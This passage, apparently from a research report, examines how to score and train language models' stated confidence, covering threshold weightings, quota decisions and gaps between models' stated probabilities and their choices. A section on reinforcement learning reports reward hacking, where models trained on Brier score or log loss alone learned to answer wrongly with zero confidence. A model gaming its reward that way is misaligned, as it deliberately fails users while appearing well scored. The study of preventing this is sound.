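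Isotonic regression overfits when labels are scarce. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite evidence that Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve with two parameters, does better in that case. They also warn that recalibrating on a small or biased sample can make the probabilities worse.

### Scoring raw or corrected confidence

Models can rank differently depending on whether a deployer takes their stated confidence at face value or corrects it. Over thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, the overconfident model A ranks behind the calibrated model B if the deployer takes A's stated 0.99 at face value, with an average payoff of −0.61 against B's 0. If the deployer instead reads A's 0.99 as 0.96, its true accuracy, A's average payoff rises to 0.03 and A ranks ahead of B.

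Among the breast-cancer models, XGBoost had a slightly better log loss than the logistic regressions but a worse ROC area. Flores and colleagues explain this by splitting log loss into a part due to miscalibration and a part that remains after the miscalibration is corrected. XGBoost was much better calibrated but slightly worse at separating patients. On log loss, a clinic would prefer XGBoost if it uses the risk estimates without correction, but a logistic model if it can correct them reliably.

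An evaluator should publish both the raw score and the corrected score, using the same weighting for each. The raw score applies to people who take the model's stated confidence as is, including the many chatbot users who have no labeled data to correct it with. A company that will run its own tests on the model first can use the corrected score. The difference between the two shows how much the correction helps.

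Flores and colleagues fit their correction to the same test data they use to compute the corrected score. This is fine for explaining a result, but it makes every model look a little better than it is. For choosing between models, it is better to fit the correction on separate answers, as Wu and colleagues did, and to use about as many labels as a buyer could realistically collect. A correction fitted on 100,000 labels is weak evidence of how a model would perform for a pharmacy that can check only 500.

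### Other ways of setting the cut-off

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the term "threshold choice method" for any rule that turns costs into a cut-off. For each method, they work out which familiar score tracks a user's average loss when decision thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| How the user sets the cut-off | What she has to know | Score that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off whatever the costs | her costs at the time of evaluation, if the cut-off is to suit them | accuracy |
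| Equal to her decision threshold | her costs, and that the probabilities are reliable | Brier score |
| At random between 0 and 1 | nothing | mean absolute error |
| So that she acts on a share 1 − t of the cases | her costs, and that the ranking is reliable | ROC area |
| So that she acts on a random share of the cases | nothing | ROC area |
| The best one for her costs on labeled data | her costs, and that the labeled data resemble later cases | refinement loss |

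Refinement loss here is the Brier score that remains after isotonic correction, so the last row applies to a deployer who corrects the confidence scores before using them. The paper calls refinement loss an optimistic limit, because the best cut-off on one dataset may not be the best on another.

Their main example compares a naive Bayes model, which is a simple probability model, with a decision tree. These are the average losses:

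| Cut-off | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Equal to the threshold | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Share of cases equal to 1 − t | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best on the data | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Every row uses the same weighting, but the order of the models changes. Naive Bayes ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities, so it loses when users act on those probabilities as stated and wins when they use only the ranking of cases. An evaluator who has chosen a weighting therefore still needs to know how users will use the model's stated confidence.

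For a calibrated model, a user who sets the cut-off at her threshold t has half the average loss of one who picks it at random, because the Brier score is exactly half the mean absolute error. Acting on a share 1 − t of the answers is a cruder way to use the threshold. If half the answers are right and the model separates them perfectly from the wrong ones, a user with a threshold of 0.9 would still act on only a tenth of all the answers. Averaged over all thresholds, users who follow this rule lose 1/12, while users who set the cut-off at their threshold could lose nothing if the probabilities were accurate.

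The authors recommend the Brier score when a model's probabilities are reliable or have been corrected. Otherwise, they recommend refinement loss when there is enough data to find good cut-offs and the ROC area when there isn't. Their results use an even spread of thresholds, but an evaluator can choose the weighting separately from how confidence is turned into decisions. Hand's H measure, for instance, combines the best cut-off with a density that peaks in the middle. A pharmacy could also correct the model's confidence and then count only thresholds from 0.98 to 0.995.

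### Room for only K cases

A hospital with ten free beds admits ten patients, and the eleventh has to wait even if her risk is above the threshold. Decisions are then no longer independent. Admission depends on how patients rank by predicted risk, so changing the probabilities without changing their order does not change who is admitted.

Suppose the river authority can staff flood warnings on only a limited number of nights out of 10,000. It picks the nights with the highest predicted chance of flooding.

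| Warning nights available | Floods caught with M | Floods caught with N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 500 | 45 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 55 |

N is better up to about 580 nights, and M is better beyond that. The cost ratio does not affect this, although M was clearly better at a threshold of 0.02 with no limit on warnings.

Flores and colleagues recommend net benefit among the top K cases when K is known. If the number of cases and the costs are fixed, this ranks models in the same order as counting how many of the K were real. When K varies from place to place, they recommend the ROC area. Hand's objection that the ROC area takes its thresholds from the model is weaker here, because the last case that fits into the quota does set the cut-off.

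A quota shouldn't completely replace the threshold. With N and 1,000 available nights, 900 of the warnings would go to nights with a 0.5% chance of flooding, where they do more harm than good. Flores and colleagues therefore use ranking scores only when more than K cases would benefit from action.

For models that write their own answers, the ROC area can also mislead. Suppose the pharmacy gets 1,000 questions a day, a pharmacist checks the least confident answers, and the rest go to customers unchecked. If she can check 100, 33 of J's errors reach customers, and between 13 and 14 of K's do. If she can check 400, 3 of J's errors reach customers, and 9 of K's do. The ROC area is 0.78 for J and 0.50 for K at any capacity, so it favors J even when K would leave fewer errors, because it ignores how many errors each model makes. The pharmacy should count the errors that remain after checking.

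### Models that don't act on their own numbers

Companies increasingly let a model decide whether to answer, but its decisions may not match its stated confidence. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether they do.

The researchers gave models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and then a new case. They built the tables so that the true probability for the new case was known and ranged from 0.02 to 0.98. In one conversation, the model was told it would be scored with the Brier score and stated a probability. In separate conversations, it was told the costs of the two errors and chose an action. These costs were set to give nine decision thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

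This design splits the loss from a bad decision into two parts. The first is the loss from acting on the stated probability instead of the true one. The second is the extra loss from the action the model chose, which is negative if that action was better than the one its stated probability implied. The table gives results for the hardest version, which has five features. Choices count as consistent if the model switches from acting to not acting at most once as the threshold rises.

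| Model | Consistent choices | Loss from stated probability | Extra loss from the choice | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 98% | 0.026 | −0.010 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 96% | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 84% | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 56% | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
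| Qwen 3.6 35B, no reasoning | 45% | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.093 |

GPT-5.5 states about equally good probabilities with and without reasoning, so the two modes would score about the same on any test of its stated confidence. But its decisions lose 60% more without reasoning. Qwen's choices were inconsistent in more than half the cases. For example, it might act at a threshold of 0.7 but refuse at 0.6 on the same evidence, which no single probability can explain.

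In a follow-up experiment, researchers tested why GPT-5.5's decisions sometimes differed from its stated probability. The two matched 98.4% of the time with reasoning and 87.0% without. When the researchers gave the model the probability and asked only for the decision, the figures were 100% and 87.7%. This suggests that the model can apply a threshold correctly when it reasons, and that its few mismatches probably occur because its estimate shifts slightly when it decides. Without reasoning, it seems to have trouble applying the threshold even when it is given the probability.

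The true probability depended only on how many features were present, but a model could reasonably interpret the tables differently and look only at past cases with exactly the same features. Measured against that alternative, the average total loss was 25% lower. The averages also weight thresholds unequally. Sun and colleagues divide each loss by the larger of the two error costs, which makes a threshold of 0.5 count 1.8 times as much as one of 0.1 or 0.9. The test has no thresholds above 0.9, so it doesn't cover the pharmacy's case.

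*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also finds a gap between confidence and action. Several frontier models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for errors was so extreme that they should have done so often. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, so the result may depend on the questions or the prompt.

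*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) described the same decision as a target probability, as a pair of penalties for errors, and as a bet. The thresholds inferred from weaker models' choices shifted with the wording, while those of the strongest models changed little. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, given no threshold, answered when its confidence was above about 39%. When the instructions set a threshold, a statistical model fitted to the abstention decisions showed that confidence had too little influence on them. If the threshold rose by 10 points, confidence had to rise by about 15 to leave the chance of abstaining unchanged.

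When a model's decisions do not follow its stated confidence, telling it to use a threshold of 0.9 may produce decisions that suit some other threshold. A proper score of the stated confidence would not measure this mismatch. If the model makes the decision, the evaluator should therefore state several thresholds, as in an open rubric, record what the model does at each, and apply the weighting to the resulting losses.

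If software makes the decision by comparing the stated probability with a threshold, the proper score is the right measure. This arrangement is sometimes also safer. In the test above, applying the threshold in software to the probabilities GPT-5.5 stated without reasoning would have cut the loss from 0.034 to 0.015. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it would have raised the loss from 0.016 to 0.026, so a deployer should test both arrangements.

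### How people respond to stated confidence

People react to a model's confidence, but their reactions track it less closely than the theory assumes. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants made decisions with advice from an AI. They rated their confidence in those decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it wasn't, a small but statistically significant difference.

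How a system displays uncertainty also affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three displays. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors. Giving an uncertainty for the whole output, which is closest to the confidence discussed here, lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Showing uncertainty about the relations between items led people to check fewer outside sources.

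General warnings don't solve this problem. In a preregistered experiment with 500 people seeking health information, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that messages about risk lowered trust in language models but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them.

If readers treat a stated 0.99 as 0.95, a user with a threshold of 0.97 will ignore an answer that has a 99% chance of being right, and give up an expected gain of 0.67. A model that exaggerated would serve her better. An evaluator could build this habit into the score, but the score would then reward exaggeration, which harms everyone who takes the number literally, including software. It is safer to keep the score proper and test separately at what stated confidence the model's intended users stop checking its answers.

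## What happens when models are trained on the score

Developers try to improve the scores that evaluators publish, and the most direct way is to use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a program scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The weighting affects which answers the model learns to improve and whether its confidence tends to be too high or too low.

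### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A model can get a perfect Brier score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence, and training can teach it to do so. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with either the Brier score or log loss as the only reward. In both cases, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

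Adding a point for each right answer solves the problem only if the penalty for poor confidence isn't too large. Suppose the reward is accuracy minus twice the Brier score. For an answer that is right with probability p, an honest model's expected reward is p(2p − 1). At p = 0.4 this is −0.08, which is less than the 0 that nonsense earns. With accuracy minus log loss, nonsense scores higher whenever p is below about 0.65. With accuracy minus the ordinary Brier score, the honest model's expected reward is p², which is never negative.

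The effect was clear on reading questions from which the researchers had removed two of the ten source texts. They removed only irrelevant texts from the easy questions, and both texts the model needed from the hard ones.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Accuracy minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
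| Accuracy minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the two faulty rewards, the model lost the largest share of its right answers on hard questions, where p is low. Doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy to zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On the easier BigMath, it reduced accuracy by less than one point, so a developer who tested the reward only on that dataset would have missed the fault.

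Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that a smooth reward never pays for deliberate errors if it meets two conditions, and that no other smooth proper reward has this property:

- The reward is proper, so f′(q) = (1 − q)ω(q) and g′(q) = −qω(q), with ω never negative.
- As q approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

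The second condition works because an honest model's expected reward, p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), has slope f(p) − g(p). As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises, so the slope never decreases. If the slope is at least zero at the bottom of the scale, it is at least zero everywhere, and a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

Averaged answer-or-abstain utilities meet both conditions. Each user's payoff is proper, so the average is too. When the stated confidence is close to 0, almost nobody acts, so right and wrong answers both earn about 0. BAS and accuracy minus the Brier score are averages of this kind, so they meet both conditions. Conversely, every reward that meets the conditions is such an average plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong answers, where the first is at least as large as the second.

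ConfidenceBench ranks models by the Brier score alone, which fails the second condition, so it would be a bad reward.

### How much a better answer earns

The gap f(p) − g(p) is also the rate at which the model's expected reward rises as its answer becomes more likely to be correct. It equals the gap at zero confidence plus the total weight on thresholds below p. A score with most of its weight on high thresholds therefore gives little reward for progress on hard questions. The table shows the increase in an honest model's expected reward, with the pharmacy's bounded-threshold score in the last column.

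| Chance of being right rises | Accuracy | Accuracy minus Brier | BAS | Thresholds 0.98 to 0.995 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |
| from 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0 |
| from 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

This may help explain one poor result for BAS. On the easy part of DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 reached 53% accuracy when rewarded for accuracy alone, 51% with accuracy minus the Brier score, and 33% with BAS. Large penalties for confident errors can also disrupt training, so the cause is uncertain. On the other three datasets, BAS lowered accuracy by at most about two and a half points.

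The pharmacy's score would be a poor training reward for a model that rarely reaches 98% accuracy, because most of the model's improvements would not increase its reward. The score is still a good way to choose between finished models.

### Which way an imperfect model errs

An ideal learner states the true probability under every strictly proper score, so the weighting wouldn't affect its confidence. Real models make errors, and the weighting determines how heavily each error is penalized. Suppose the true probability is 0.8. With the Brier score, stating 0.7 or 0.9 raises the expected loss by 0.01. With BAS, stating 0.7 raises it by 0.019 and stating 0.9 raises it by 0.039. If a model's stated confidence is equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below some central value, its expected BAS is highest when that value is about 0.76.

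Tan and colleagues say that a model leans this way when it is unsure of its true probability of being right, but the lean comes from errors in the probability it states. Being unsure isn't enough to cause it, since a model that puts equal odds on 0.7 and 0.9 still does best by stating 0.8.

They tested eight rewards, ordered from those expected to produce overconfidence to those expected to produce underconfidence. The "Overconfidence" rewards use a weighting proportional to 1/(t + 1/k), which falls as the threshold rises, and the "Underconfidence" rewards use the mirror image of that weighting. The last column gives Qwen 2.5's average confidence minus its accuracy on BigMath, where all eight trained versions answered correctly about 67% of the time.

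| Reward | Weight at t = 0.1 | Weight at t = 0.9 | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 0 | 31.7 |
| Overconfidence, k = 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 18.3 |
| Overconfidence, k = 4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Overconfidence, k = 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy minus Brier score | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Underconfidence, k = 1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Underconfidence, k = 4 | 1.5 | 4.8 | −4.2 |
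| BAS | 1.1 | 10.0 | 0.5 |

The first two rewards produced by far the most overconfident models. The order of the other six only roughly matches the theory. BAS should have produced the most underconfident model, but the model trained on it was almost neutral. The trend was similar on the other datasets and with two other small models, except for Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where many replies broke the required format.

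An average near zero can hide larger errors. When trained on accuracy minus the Brier score, the model was 9 points underconfident on the easiest third of BigMath, and the published figures imply that it was about 19 points overconfident on the hardest third.

Evaluators should therefore expect a lopsided weighting to have some effect on models trained on it. Extra weight at high thresholds pushes an imperfect model towards caution, which suits the pharmacy. The river authority has the opposite problem, so a weighting like 1/t, which penalizes understatement more, would suit it better.

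### Even and end-heavy weightings on mathematics

Wu, Liu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. One used the even weighting, which gives accuracy minus the Brier score, and the other used the end-heavy weighting of log loss, cut off near 0 and 1. They tested both on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME competition. "Gain from abstaining" measures how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when users abstain whenever the model's confidence is below their own threshold. It is the logarithm of that improvement, averaged over thresholds.

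| Model | Accuracy | ROC area | Brier score | Log loss | Gain from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 29% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 2.32 | 0.08 |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 36% | 0.79 | 0.52 | 1.87 | 0.10 |
| Even weighting | 40% | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| End-heavy weighting | 36% | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.21 |

Both versions separated their right answers from their wrong ones much better than GPT-5, though they solved far fewer problems. The end-heavy version gained more from abstaining, also on two years of AIME problems. But the even version had better log loss, the score the end-heavy reward was based on. The end-heavy version also used a different training algorithm, chosen because it made that reward more stable, so the weighting may not have caused these differences.

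The researchers also tested the even version on SimpleQA without training it on factual questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and its Brier score improved from 0.76 to 0.34. They conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. Some of the calibration clearly carried over, but the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, and at least 40% of its answers were wrong with a stated confidence of 50% or more. Its accuracy minus its Brier score was −0.28, so on an even weighting users would have done better to ignore the model.

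### Training with a stated threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues had first tried to train a model to decide for itself whether to answer. Each training prompt included a random threshold t, and the reward was the payoff that BAS uses at that threshold. The attempt failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often even at t = 0. They concluded that random thresholds made the reward too noisy to learn from.

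He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, blame the training algorithm, GRPO. It samples several replies to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the replies are right and half are wrong. The rewards are 1 and −1 at t = 0.5, and 1 and −9 at t = 0.9. After the subtraction and division, they are 1 and −1 in both cases, so the model gets no signal that t = 0.9 calls for more caution. Groups of replies that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some of this signal, but these were rare.

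Without the division, the model loses 99 points for an error at t = 0.99, which can outweigh everything else in the batch. The researchers therefore multiplied all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. This doesn't change when the model should answer, but it lowers the stake from 1/(1 − t) to 1 as b rises. Over the range of thresholds they used, training began with the weighting of BAS and ended with that of the Brier score. Neither weighting worked well for the whole of training, since the abstention rate swung sharply with b fixed at 0 and the model hardly distinguished one threshold from another with b fixed at 1.

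With the new method, a 4-billion-parameter model became more cautious as the stated threshold rose, but not cautious enough. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A model that followed a threshold of 0.9 correctly would be right more than 90% of the time when it answered. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, accuracy fell short of the stated threshold by 0.38 on average, barely better than the 0.39 for a model rewarded only for accuracy.

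He and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler approach, which trained a model on accuracy minus the Brier score and used a separate rule to turn its stated confidence into decisions. With equal stakes at each threshold, the simpler approach scored higher per question at 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214) and lower at 30 billion (0.236 against 0.261). Its larger model stated confidence only in steps of 0.1, while the new method responded to thresholds 0.01 apart. The researchers trained on thresholds up to 0.90 and tested up to 0.95, so the results don't cover the pharmacy's range.

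### A separate model for each penalty

Another option is to fix the penalty for each model. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5 points per error, it abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, and fewer than 2% of its replies were wrong. A penalty of 10 brought errors below 1%.

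At a penalty of 20, equivalent to a threshold of 0.95, the model abstained on every question. Once a model always abstains, every reply earns 0, so the reward no longer helps it learn which answers are reliable enough to give.

Each model did best, relative to the others, at penalties near the one it was trained with. The model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 per puzzle with no penalty for errors but −2.36 with a penalty of 20 points per error. The model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. On harder mathematics problems, with a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.8% and raised abstentions from near zero to 34%. The pattern was weaker on these problems, where the model trained with a given penalty scored best under it for only three of the five penalties.

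Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on mathematics with randomly chosen penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. For the puzzles, they used a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation. If they also used it for mathematics, that division can't fully explain why it is hard to train one model to follow many thresholds.

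### Tuning to a published weighting

The fixed-penalty results suggest that publishing a weighting encourages developers to tune models to it, and that a model tuned to one threshold can do badly at another. Tuning helps the model's users if the weighting represents them. A developer can't raise a proper score by making the model report a probability that differs from its own estimate, and a score that meets the second condition of Tan and colleagues doesn't reward bad answers either. But the model may do badly for people whose thresholds have little or no weight.

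Hiding the weighting wouldn't solve this. A developer would have to guess it, but could tune the model to the average of several possible weightings, which is itself a weighting. If the model decides when to answer, secrecy can make matters worse. Suppose an evaluator secretly picks a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 for a wrong answer to each question, with equal odds. The model's best strategy is to assume the average penalty, 3.6, and answer whenever its confidence exceeds 0.78. That threshold is too high when the penalty is 0 and too low when it is 10. A hidden weighting also prevents users from checking whose losses it represents.

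Varying the thresholds openly is more promising, because a model tuned to only one of them scores badly on the others. Evaluators can state the penalty in each question, as in an open rubric. They can also ask for a probability and score it over a range of thresholds, so the model doesn't have to learn a different policy for each one.

Among proper scores, training on the exact weighting used in evaluation seems to matter less than including confidence in the reward at all. On BigMath, the model trained on BAS scored 0.525 on accuracy minus the Brier score, slightly above the 0.515 of the model trained on that combined measure. The model rewarded only for accuracy scored 0.357. These are small models, and none of the four studies examined how commercial developers respond to a leaderboard.

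Developers can also tune a model to the test questions. Keeping the questions private, as ConfidenceBench does, helps prevent this, and an evaluator can still publish the weighting. The evaluator can also report results under a second weighting, so that buyers can see whether a model's lead depends on the first.
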